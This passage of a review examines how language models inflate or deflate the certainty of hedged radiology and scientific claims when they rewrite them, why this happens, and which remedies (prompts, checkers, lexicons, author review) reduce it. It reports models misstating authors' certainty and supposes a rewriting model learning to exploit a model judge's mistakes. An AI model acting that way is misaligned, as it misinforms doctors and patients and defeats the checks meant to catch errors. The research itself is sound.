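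The correction can also mislead readers. A doctor who has worked with this radiologist for years may already know that "possible" tends to mean 70 percent, and would adjust "probable" upwards too. In the survey by Mityul and colleagues, at least half of the patients took "probably" to mean 100 percent. For them, the correction would replace an estimate that is 20 points too low with one that is 30 points too high.

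The 70 percent also has to be based on recorded outcomes for the right disease and hospital. Otherwise, "probable" would express only the model's estimate under the radiologist's name.

A visible comment avoids the deception. The model could keep "possible COPD" and add that 70 percent of patients at this hospital whose reports used that wording turned out to have the disease. The reader would then see both the radiologist's wording and the past outcomes. A doctor who already adjusts for the radiologist's habits would also know not to adjust twice.

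The comment needs the same outcome data as the silent correction, and it can't separate the habitual hedges from the borderline cases either. It may also affect how carefully people check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions, found that one way of displaying a model's uncertainty made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches, even though they agreed with the AI no more often. A doctor who sees a precise-looking 70 percent might similarly be less likely to phone the radiologist.

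The case against silently correcting the radiologist's wording is stronger. A rewriter with good outcome data should include it in a comment or, better, show it to the radiologist before the report goes out, as Wang and colleagues propose. If the radiologist then decides to write "probable", a faithful rewrite will be better calibrated too.

### Do models strengthen what they believe?

Models that inflate certainty are rarely making a considered correction of this kind. A model may state a claim more firmly than the author did because it believes the claim. Belem and colleagues tested this explanation on their set of scientific findings. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed each claim and how certain it was, and combined the answers into one score. They then compared the scores with how the model's rewrites had changed the certainty of the claims.

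The correlation between the model's stated confidence in a claim and the increase in certainty when it rewrote that claim was about −0.1, measured by Kendall's tau. If the model's confidence were causing the inflation, the correlation should have been clearly positive. A tau of −0.1 means that, ignoring ties, the claim with the higher stated confidence in a random pair had the larger increase in certainty only about 45 percent of the time, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance.

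This counts against belief as the main cause but doesn't rule it out. The test relied on the models' stated confidence, which is a poor guide to their internal confidence. The models may also have supported nearly all the findings, which would leave too little variation to detect a correlation.

A related explanation is that models revert to familiar wording. Their training data probably included many general scientific claims, often in firmer versions, but not the findings from a particular patient's X-ray. This would fit Belem and colleagues' finding that models distorted certainty less often in radiology sentences than in scientific ones, though they offer it only as a possibility.

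### Is it just shortening?

Removing a hedge shortens a sentence, so a model rewriting for brevity might inflate certainty as a side effect. Scientific and medical authors hedge a lot, so even careless cutting would make their claims sound more certain more often than less certain.

Length seems to partly explain the shift in summaries, where the model has to cut something, but it is a weaker explanation for single sentences. Belem and colleagues adjusted for differences in length, also compared rewrites of matched length, and concluded that length did not fully explain the inflation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 also strengthened about a fifth of the scientific findings that already sounded confident. Such sentences have few hedges to remove, so the models must often have made other changes, such as choosing a stronger verb.

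A comparison between radiology and science also suggests that models did not lose hedges mainly by accident while cutting words. Belem and colleagues' radiology texts contained 4.84 markers of certainty or doubt per 100 words, and the scientific findings only 1.54, so accidental loss should have distorted the radiology sentences more, but models distorted them less. When models repeatedly paraphrased their own output, however, inflation kept growing in radiology while it levelled off in science, perhaps because the radiology sentences still had hedges left to weaken.

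Random word choice doesn't explain the pattern either. Models normally choose each word partly at random, but when Belem and colleagues made them always choose the most likely word, distortion rose in every model, mostly towards more certainty. Models seem to tend towards firmer wording by default.

A sentence's original certainty might also matter, because a very tentative sentence has more room to become surer than less sure. To check this, the researchers compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty sentences. Four of the five models strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific findings, while models weakened only 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. If the models were simply moving every sentence towards medium certainty, the two ranges should have been about the same.

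### Habits from the training text

Models learn from many kinds of text, in which writers express doubt differently. Journalists often write that scientists "have discovered" something, while radiologists hedge by convention in their reports. A model might pick up these habits and apply them regardless of the confidence expressed in the source. Du and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from text in which writers had removed hedges for simplicity.

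Some of the evidence fits the idea that models distort certainty when they imitate journalism. When Belem and colleagues asked for news versions of scientific findings, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 distorted certainty most often and adopted the phrasing of science journalism, with stronger verbs and openings such as "Researchers have". GPT-5.4-nano distorted certainty least and mostly kept the scientists' own "we find".

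In Belem and colleagues' comparison, human journalists changed certainty less often than any of the models did, and Pei and Jurgens found that science news was on average less certain than the papers behind it. A model that copied real journalism accurately should therefore have done better, though it may have copied an exaggerated version of journalism instead. Imitating a genre also can't explain why models inflate certainty in plain paraphrases, where nobody asked for a change of style, unless they treat paraphrase as its own genre.

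To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text with different amounts of hedging and then compare their rewrites. None of the rewriting studies did this.

### Training that rewards confident answers

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through post-training. They show it examples of good answers and then reward the kinds of answers people prefer. If people prefer confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident.

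The best evidence comes from Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Belem and colleagues. They compared models at different stages of training and found that a preference for expressions of strong certainty appeared after training on human feedback. The reward models, which score answers during this training, gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty, and the people whose preferences were used to train the reward models also disfavoured them.

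But they studied question answering, where a model that drops "I think" omits its own uncertainty. In a rewriting task, the source text already expresses the writer's uncertainty, and the prompt often asks the model to keep the meaning. Models that sound too sure when answering questions may well do the same when rewriting, but that needs to be tested separately.

Other results suggest that the effect of post-training isn't simple. Terranova and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that their hidden probabilities became worse calibrated but their stated confidence became better calibrated. Belem and colleagues tested only post-trained models, and one of them, Llama 3.3, weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. Liao and colleagues found that a recent OpenAI model added a lot of doubt when the prompt mentioned peer reviewers. Post-training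 can evidently produce models that express too much or too little certainty, depending on the model and the request.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether post-training causes the inflation, because several developers publish both the raw and the post-trained versions of their open models. They could give both versions the same sentences to paraphrase. If the raw version inflated certainty just as much, post-training would not be the cause. Neither post-training nor genre habits has yet been shown to cause inflation in rewriting. The evidence is against the model's own belief being the main cause, and shortening seems to account for only part of the effect.

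### Recognising a hedge and keeping it

Models may not understand hedges well enough to preserve them. Du and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts from clinical notes, each with a medical claim, and definitions of their five levels of certainty. Gemini had to find the words that showed the claim's status and choose the right level. It chose correctly 78.4 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

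It did best on claims of certain absence, such as "no pneumonia", and worst on the "possible" level, which it often failed to separate from the levels next to it. Its accuracy on individual claims hardly changed when the researchers showed it several at once. It had more trouble putting claims in order, ranking two correctly 86 percent of the time but a full set of five only 48 percent of the time.

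Yet in its own summaries and patient versions, Gemini kept the original level for fewer than half of the surviving claims. The different mixtures of claims in the two tests don't explain the gap. The 500 extracts had equal numbers from each level, while the full benchmark has far more negations, but weighting Gemini's score for each level by how common that level is in the benchmark still gives about 79 percent.

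Du and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly that models give uncertainty too little priority when producing short, fluent text, rather than that they fail to recognise it. That seems plausible, but the gap between recognising uncertainty and preserving it is probably smaller than measured. In the classification test, Gemini was given one short extract and told what to look for. In the rewriting test, it had to handle a whole document, and the software may have missed some reworded hedges.

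The result also doesn't explain why the model gives hedges a low priority. A model might drop them because it has learned to word short summaries firmly, or because training rewarded decisive answers. In either case, the model would recognise "possible" when asked but still delete it.

### What confident wording does to readers

Studies of chatbots suggest that readers respond to how sure a model sounds. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) found that stating uncertainty in ordinary language can reduce overreliance on a model among people looking for information. But readers may still overestimate a model's confidence when it hedges, according to Terranova and colleagues, who cite *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025).

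*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports the same problem in languages other than English. Belem and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2025) and Guingrich and colleagues (2026), who found that more confident model output changed people's beliefs more.

Sounding more confident doesn't always make a model more trusted, though. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a model more when it expressed medium uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites their study and Kim's as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve users' satisfaction and accuracy. A developer who removes hedges to make a product seem more trustworthy may therefore reduce users' trust in it.

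How a system shows its uncertainty also affects people's decisions. In the experiment on AI-assisted decisions, marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* concludes that these word-level cues can make people accept more of the output without helping them find errors. Marking uncertainty once for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final decisions.

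Most of this evidence comes from controlled studies, in which researchers change the wording and watch what people do. Everyday use is harder to study. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, notes that the records show what users type next but mostly don't show what they believe or later decide. For example, someone may read a confident answer, say thank you and then check it elsewhere.

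The studies also concern a model's own answers, so participants usually knew that they were judging an AI. The reader of a rewritten radiology report, however, thinks the confidence is the radiologist's, so a patient who has learned to doubt chatbots has no reason to apply that doubt to "you have pneumonia." The closest evidence on this situation is Röttger and colleagues' experiment on political paragraphs, in which AI assistance made the writers seem more confident, but it measured readers' impressions rather than their decisions.

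## What reduces the distortion

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to keep the author's level of certainty. Belem and colleagues tried this by adding three instructions, one at a time, to their prompts for paraphrases and news versions of scientific findings. The instructions told the models, in order, to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (make things up), and to preserve "the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average distortion rate of the five models fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news.

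The general instructions produced most of the reduction, lowering the rates to 42.8 and 47.3 percent before the researchers added the instruction about certainty. But the general instructions reduced inflation and deflation roughly in proportion, so inflation remained more common. Only the instruction about certainty made the two about equally common. In paraphrases, it seems to have done so partly by causing more deflation, because inflation fell by about 5 points at that step but the total fell by less than 3.

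With all three instructions, about 19 of every 100 paraphrases sounded surer than the source, 21 sounded less sure and 60 sounded the same. The changes nearly cancel on average, which helps someone who reads all 100 for a general impression of a field, but not someone who reads only one. If a model changes "possible" to "likely" in one patient's report and "likely" to "possible" in another's, the average certainty stays the same, but both patients' doctors are misinformed.

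The paraphrasing prompt also told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which may have made the task harder than necessary because a model had to find another way to say "may" that was exactly as strong. This rule can't fully explain the distortion, because the news prompt didn't include it and had almost the same distortion rate. The researchers did not test the instructions on radiology text.

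Du and colleagues tested a stricter "guarded" prompt on clinical documents, telling models not to turn uncertain or hedged statements into definite ones. The last two columns below show the share of claims that survived multiplied by the share of those that kept their level of doubt.

| Rewrite | Same level, basic prompt | Same level, guarded prompt | Intact (of all source claims), basic | Intact (of all source claims), guarded |
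|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 62.5% | 23.9% | 42.4% |
| Summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 62.5% | 22.8% | 39.0% |
| Summary, gpt-oss-120b | 44.4% | 56.2% | 23.7% | 33.3% |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.6% | 43.4% | 11.0% | 15.9% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 46.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 37.8% | 47.7% | 18.2% | 24.1% |

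Preservation rose by 12 to 19 points in summaries and by 7 to 10 in patient versions. The gap may be partly an artefact, because the software handles everyday wording poorly.

The sentence about hedges may not explain all of the improvement. The guarded prompt also included instructions to add nothing and to stay close to the original level of detail. There is less need to cut hedges when a summary keeps more detail, and Claude's guarded summaries kept 68 percent of the source claims, up from 55 percent. Du and colleagues could separate the two effects by adding only the sentence about hedges and comparing summaries of equal length.

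That sentence also forbids only added certainty, so a model could obey it by hedging everything. The guarded prompts didn't noticeably increase over-hedging of claims that were already uncertain, but the benchmark can't detect when a model weakens a firm diagnosis.

### Asking for accuracy can backfire

Peters and Chin-Yee tried two more general prompts in their study of how models broaden scientific findings. One told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). With this prompt, DeepSeek drew broad conclusions from 87 of the 100 medical abstracts, up from 46 with a simple request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count fell from 31 to 24.

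The other prompt told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step. It made no significant difference overall, but only because it moved the models' results in opposite directions. DeepSeek rose from 46 to 68, while Llama 3.3 fell from 89 to 76.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the first result to the way people who are told not to think of a pink elephant can't stop thinking of one, but they haven't tested this explanation. A simpler possibility is that "accurate" doesn't specify which features of the text to keep. A model may not treat changing "caffeine did not" to "caffeine does not" as an inaccuracy. Liao and colleagues found that asking for scientific accuracy made models add doubts, which also suggests that the word is too vague. It's probably better to name the feature to keep, such as certainty, tense or the group of patients.

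Changing the randomness of the model's word choice doesn't reliably reduce distortion. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the least random setting cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent, but Belem and colleagues found that it increased certainty distortion in every model. The two studies measured different things in different models, so both results could be right.

### Copying the hedge, or choosing from a list

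A system could keep the original hedges word for word. Software would mark each hedge and the finding it qualifies, such as "cannot be excluded" and "pulmonary embolism", and the model would have to keep both phrases unchanged while rewriting the text around them. A text search could then confirm that they had survived. None of the studies of expert text has tested this design. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It found that software that rewrote conversations into stored notes turned hedged remarks into statements of fact, while software that stored the original wording kept the hedges.

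Copying hedges word for word has limits. Software that relies on a list of hedging phrases will miss doubt expressed in a whole clause, such as a remark that the patient moved during the scan. The model could copy the hedge but attach it to the wrong diagnosis. The prose is also likely to be stilted, particularly in a patient letter where a friendly sentence is followed by "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded".

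A fixed lexicon in the prompt allows more natural wording. Khatami and colleagues showed that GPT-4o will use such a lexicon when it writes new impressions, but they did not ask it to preserve the certainty in someone else's text. In a rewrite, the model would first have to match the radiologist's phrase to an entry in the lexicon. If it put "suggestive of" at 50 percent when the radiologist meant 75, the lexicon would not correct the mistake and would make it seem more authoritative.

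*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a finer version, in which a lexicon gives each hedge a beta distribution, like the curves that Wang and colleagues fitted to radiologists' phrases. The method prompts a model to reword a response to match the confidence of the chosen hedges. It adjusts answers that a model wrote itself, but someone could adapt it by looking up the curve for the radiologist's phrase and choosing a plain phrase with a similar curve. A group of language models supplied the curves, though, and a version for patients would need curves from patients.

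### A checker, step by step

Belem et al. and Du et al. both suggest checking the model's rewrite, but neither group tested this. Such a check could catch the change in wording in one of Belem et al.'s examples. A radiologist noted consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) in the right lower lobe, "concerning for pneumonia". In a model's simplified version, the X-ray showed a cloudy area in the lower right lung, "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia".

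1. The checker splits the source into two claims. The radiologist stated the consolidation flatly and hedged the pneumonia with "concerning for".
2. It finds each claim in the rewrite. The cloudy area corresponds to the consolidation, and the pneumonia is still called pneumonia.
3. It compares the certainty of each pair, once in each order. The first pair matches, but "a strong likelihood" sounds surer than "concerning for".
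4. It rejects the sentence and tells the rewriting model which phrase changed. The model tries again, perhaps with "which may be a sign of pneumonia".
5. It checks the new sentence in the same way. If that also fails, it restores the radiologist's phrase or asks a person.

The result depends on which checker is used in the third step. Belem and colleagues' model judge rated the simplified sentence as clearly more certain, but an older classifier detected no difference and would have accepted it. A checker based on Du and colleagues' levels could give different results, because they list "concerning for" as "probable" in the main text and as "possible" in the appendix. With the main text's list, the checker would probably accept "a strong likelihood" and reject the more cautious second attempt, while with the appendix's list it would do the opposite.

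The judge can also reject a reasonable sentence. In another example, a radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart would be difficult to exclude, and a model wrote that it was difficult to determine whether there was any. Both sentences leave open whether there is fluid, but the judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain.

Belem and colleagues' early judge caught 95 percent of changes and wrongly flagged 13 percent of unchanged sentences. If 25 of 100 sentences had changed, a checker with the same error rates would reject about 34, including 10 that had not changed. If only 5 had changed, it would reject about 17, including 12 that had not changed.

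*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested a real checker and found a similar problem. Six AI agents (models that can act in other software) worked through simulated radiology paperwork, such as summaries for meetings about cancer patients. Before the system saved an entry, a second model, the checker, compared its certainty ("possible" or "definite"), negation, timing and other details with the source documents. If the checker blocked an entry, it gave a reason, and the agent could revise the entry twice.

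Without safeguards, 19.4 percent of the runs contained a serious error, such as recording a finding on the wrong side of the body. Fixed rules lowered this to 16.7 percent. Adding the checker lowered it to 13.2 percent, a further drop of 3.5 points (plausible range 0.7 to 6.3). About two thirds of the blocked actions would have been harmless, but the agents still succeeded at their tasks about as often as before, presumably because they could revise.

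These figures cover all kinds of errors, and certainty was only part of one of the eight categories. The researchers also scored only structured entries, in which the agent recorded the certainty of each statement separately, not free text. The study therefore shows that a checker can catch some serious errors, but not how well it would preserve hedges in a paragraph.

Belem and colleagues also suggest having a model write several versions and choosing the one that best preserves the certainty. This can help only if at least one version keeps the hedge. Relying on the judge to choose also favours versions with faults that the judge doesn't detect.

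### Training a model to preserve certainty

Developers could train models on pairs of source texts and rewrites that express the same certainty, or reward them for producing such rewrites. Belem et al. and Du et al. propose both approaches but have tested neither.

Existing training methods aim to make a model's wording reflect its own uncertainty rather than a source's. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) adds hedges to a model's answers without changing the content, then trains the model on the results. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* includes a similar rewriting step, in which a model inserts hedges from a supplied list. These methods show that hedges can be added without deliberately changing the rest of a sentence, but they choose hedges based on the model's confidence, and a rewrite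 would have to choose them based on the source.

Du and colleagues suggest training on their benchmark, which contains only hedged and negated claims. A model rewarded for its scores there would not be penalized for adding "possible" to every firm diagnosis, so the training set would also need confident sentences. If the reward came from a model judge, the rewriting model could also learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, and researchers would need human readers to check whether it had improved.

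### Adding a number or asking the author

A radiologist could write a probability next to a hedging phrase. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, a review, gives the example of a simple 4-centimetre ovarian cyst in a woman past menopause. The radiologist can use a standard category that means "almost certainly benign", with a risk of important cancer below 0.5 percent, instead of adding that "cancer cannot be excluded". Software can check whether a rewrite kept "0.5 percent" more easily than it can judge whether two phrases are equally strong. The rewriting studies haven't tested whether models preserve such numbers better than hedges.

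A numeric probability in a radiology report has to come from the radiologist or from data on similar patients. If a rewriting model changes "possible" to "possible (50 percent)", it adds precision that the radiologist never expressed.

Software could instead list each hedge that the model had altered or dropped, with the old and new wording side by side, and let the radiologist who wrote the report accept the change or restore the original. This is only a proposal. The list could be short, since Du and colleagues' documents contain an average of 7.65 hedged or negated claims. At the rates for Gemini's guarded summaries, about two would express a different level of doubt and three would be missing.

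Only the author knows the intended certainty, so having the author review the rewrite is the only remedy that could catch a badly chosen phrase that was rewritten faithfully. But review takes time, and radiologists who see too many false alarms may start approving everything without reading it. It also can't help a patient who pastes a report into a chatbot at home, because the radiologist will never see the result.

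### When the original wording is the problem

Keeping the exact phrase can mislead patients. In the survey by Mityul and colleagues, patients took "cannot be excluded" as a stronger warning than radiologists did. A version written for patients could keep the phrase and explain it, for example by adding that the scan can't show this condition well. But the explanation has to be true of that scan, and a model may not be able to tell from the report whether it is.

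A faithful rewrite also passes on evasive wording. *The rules of actionable reporting* argues that vague reports fail at their main purpose because the referring doctor doesn't know what to do next. In the Bangkok appendicitis study, a second reading resolved about a fifth of the indeterminate reports. A model that preserved the wording of those reports would have left the surgeon no better informed.

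Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues recommend that radiologists use certainty terms more consistently, with three levels. Software could help by flagging an ambiguous "cannot be excluded" before the radiologist signs the report. The radiologist could then clarify whether the phrase means a low probability or a limitation of the scan, and later rewrites would start from a clearer sentence.
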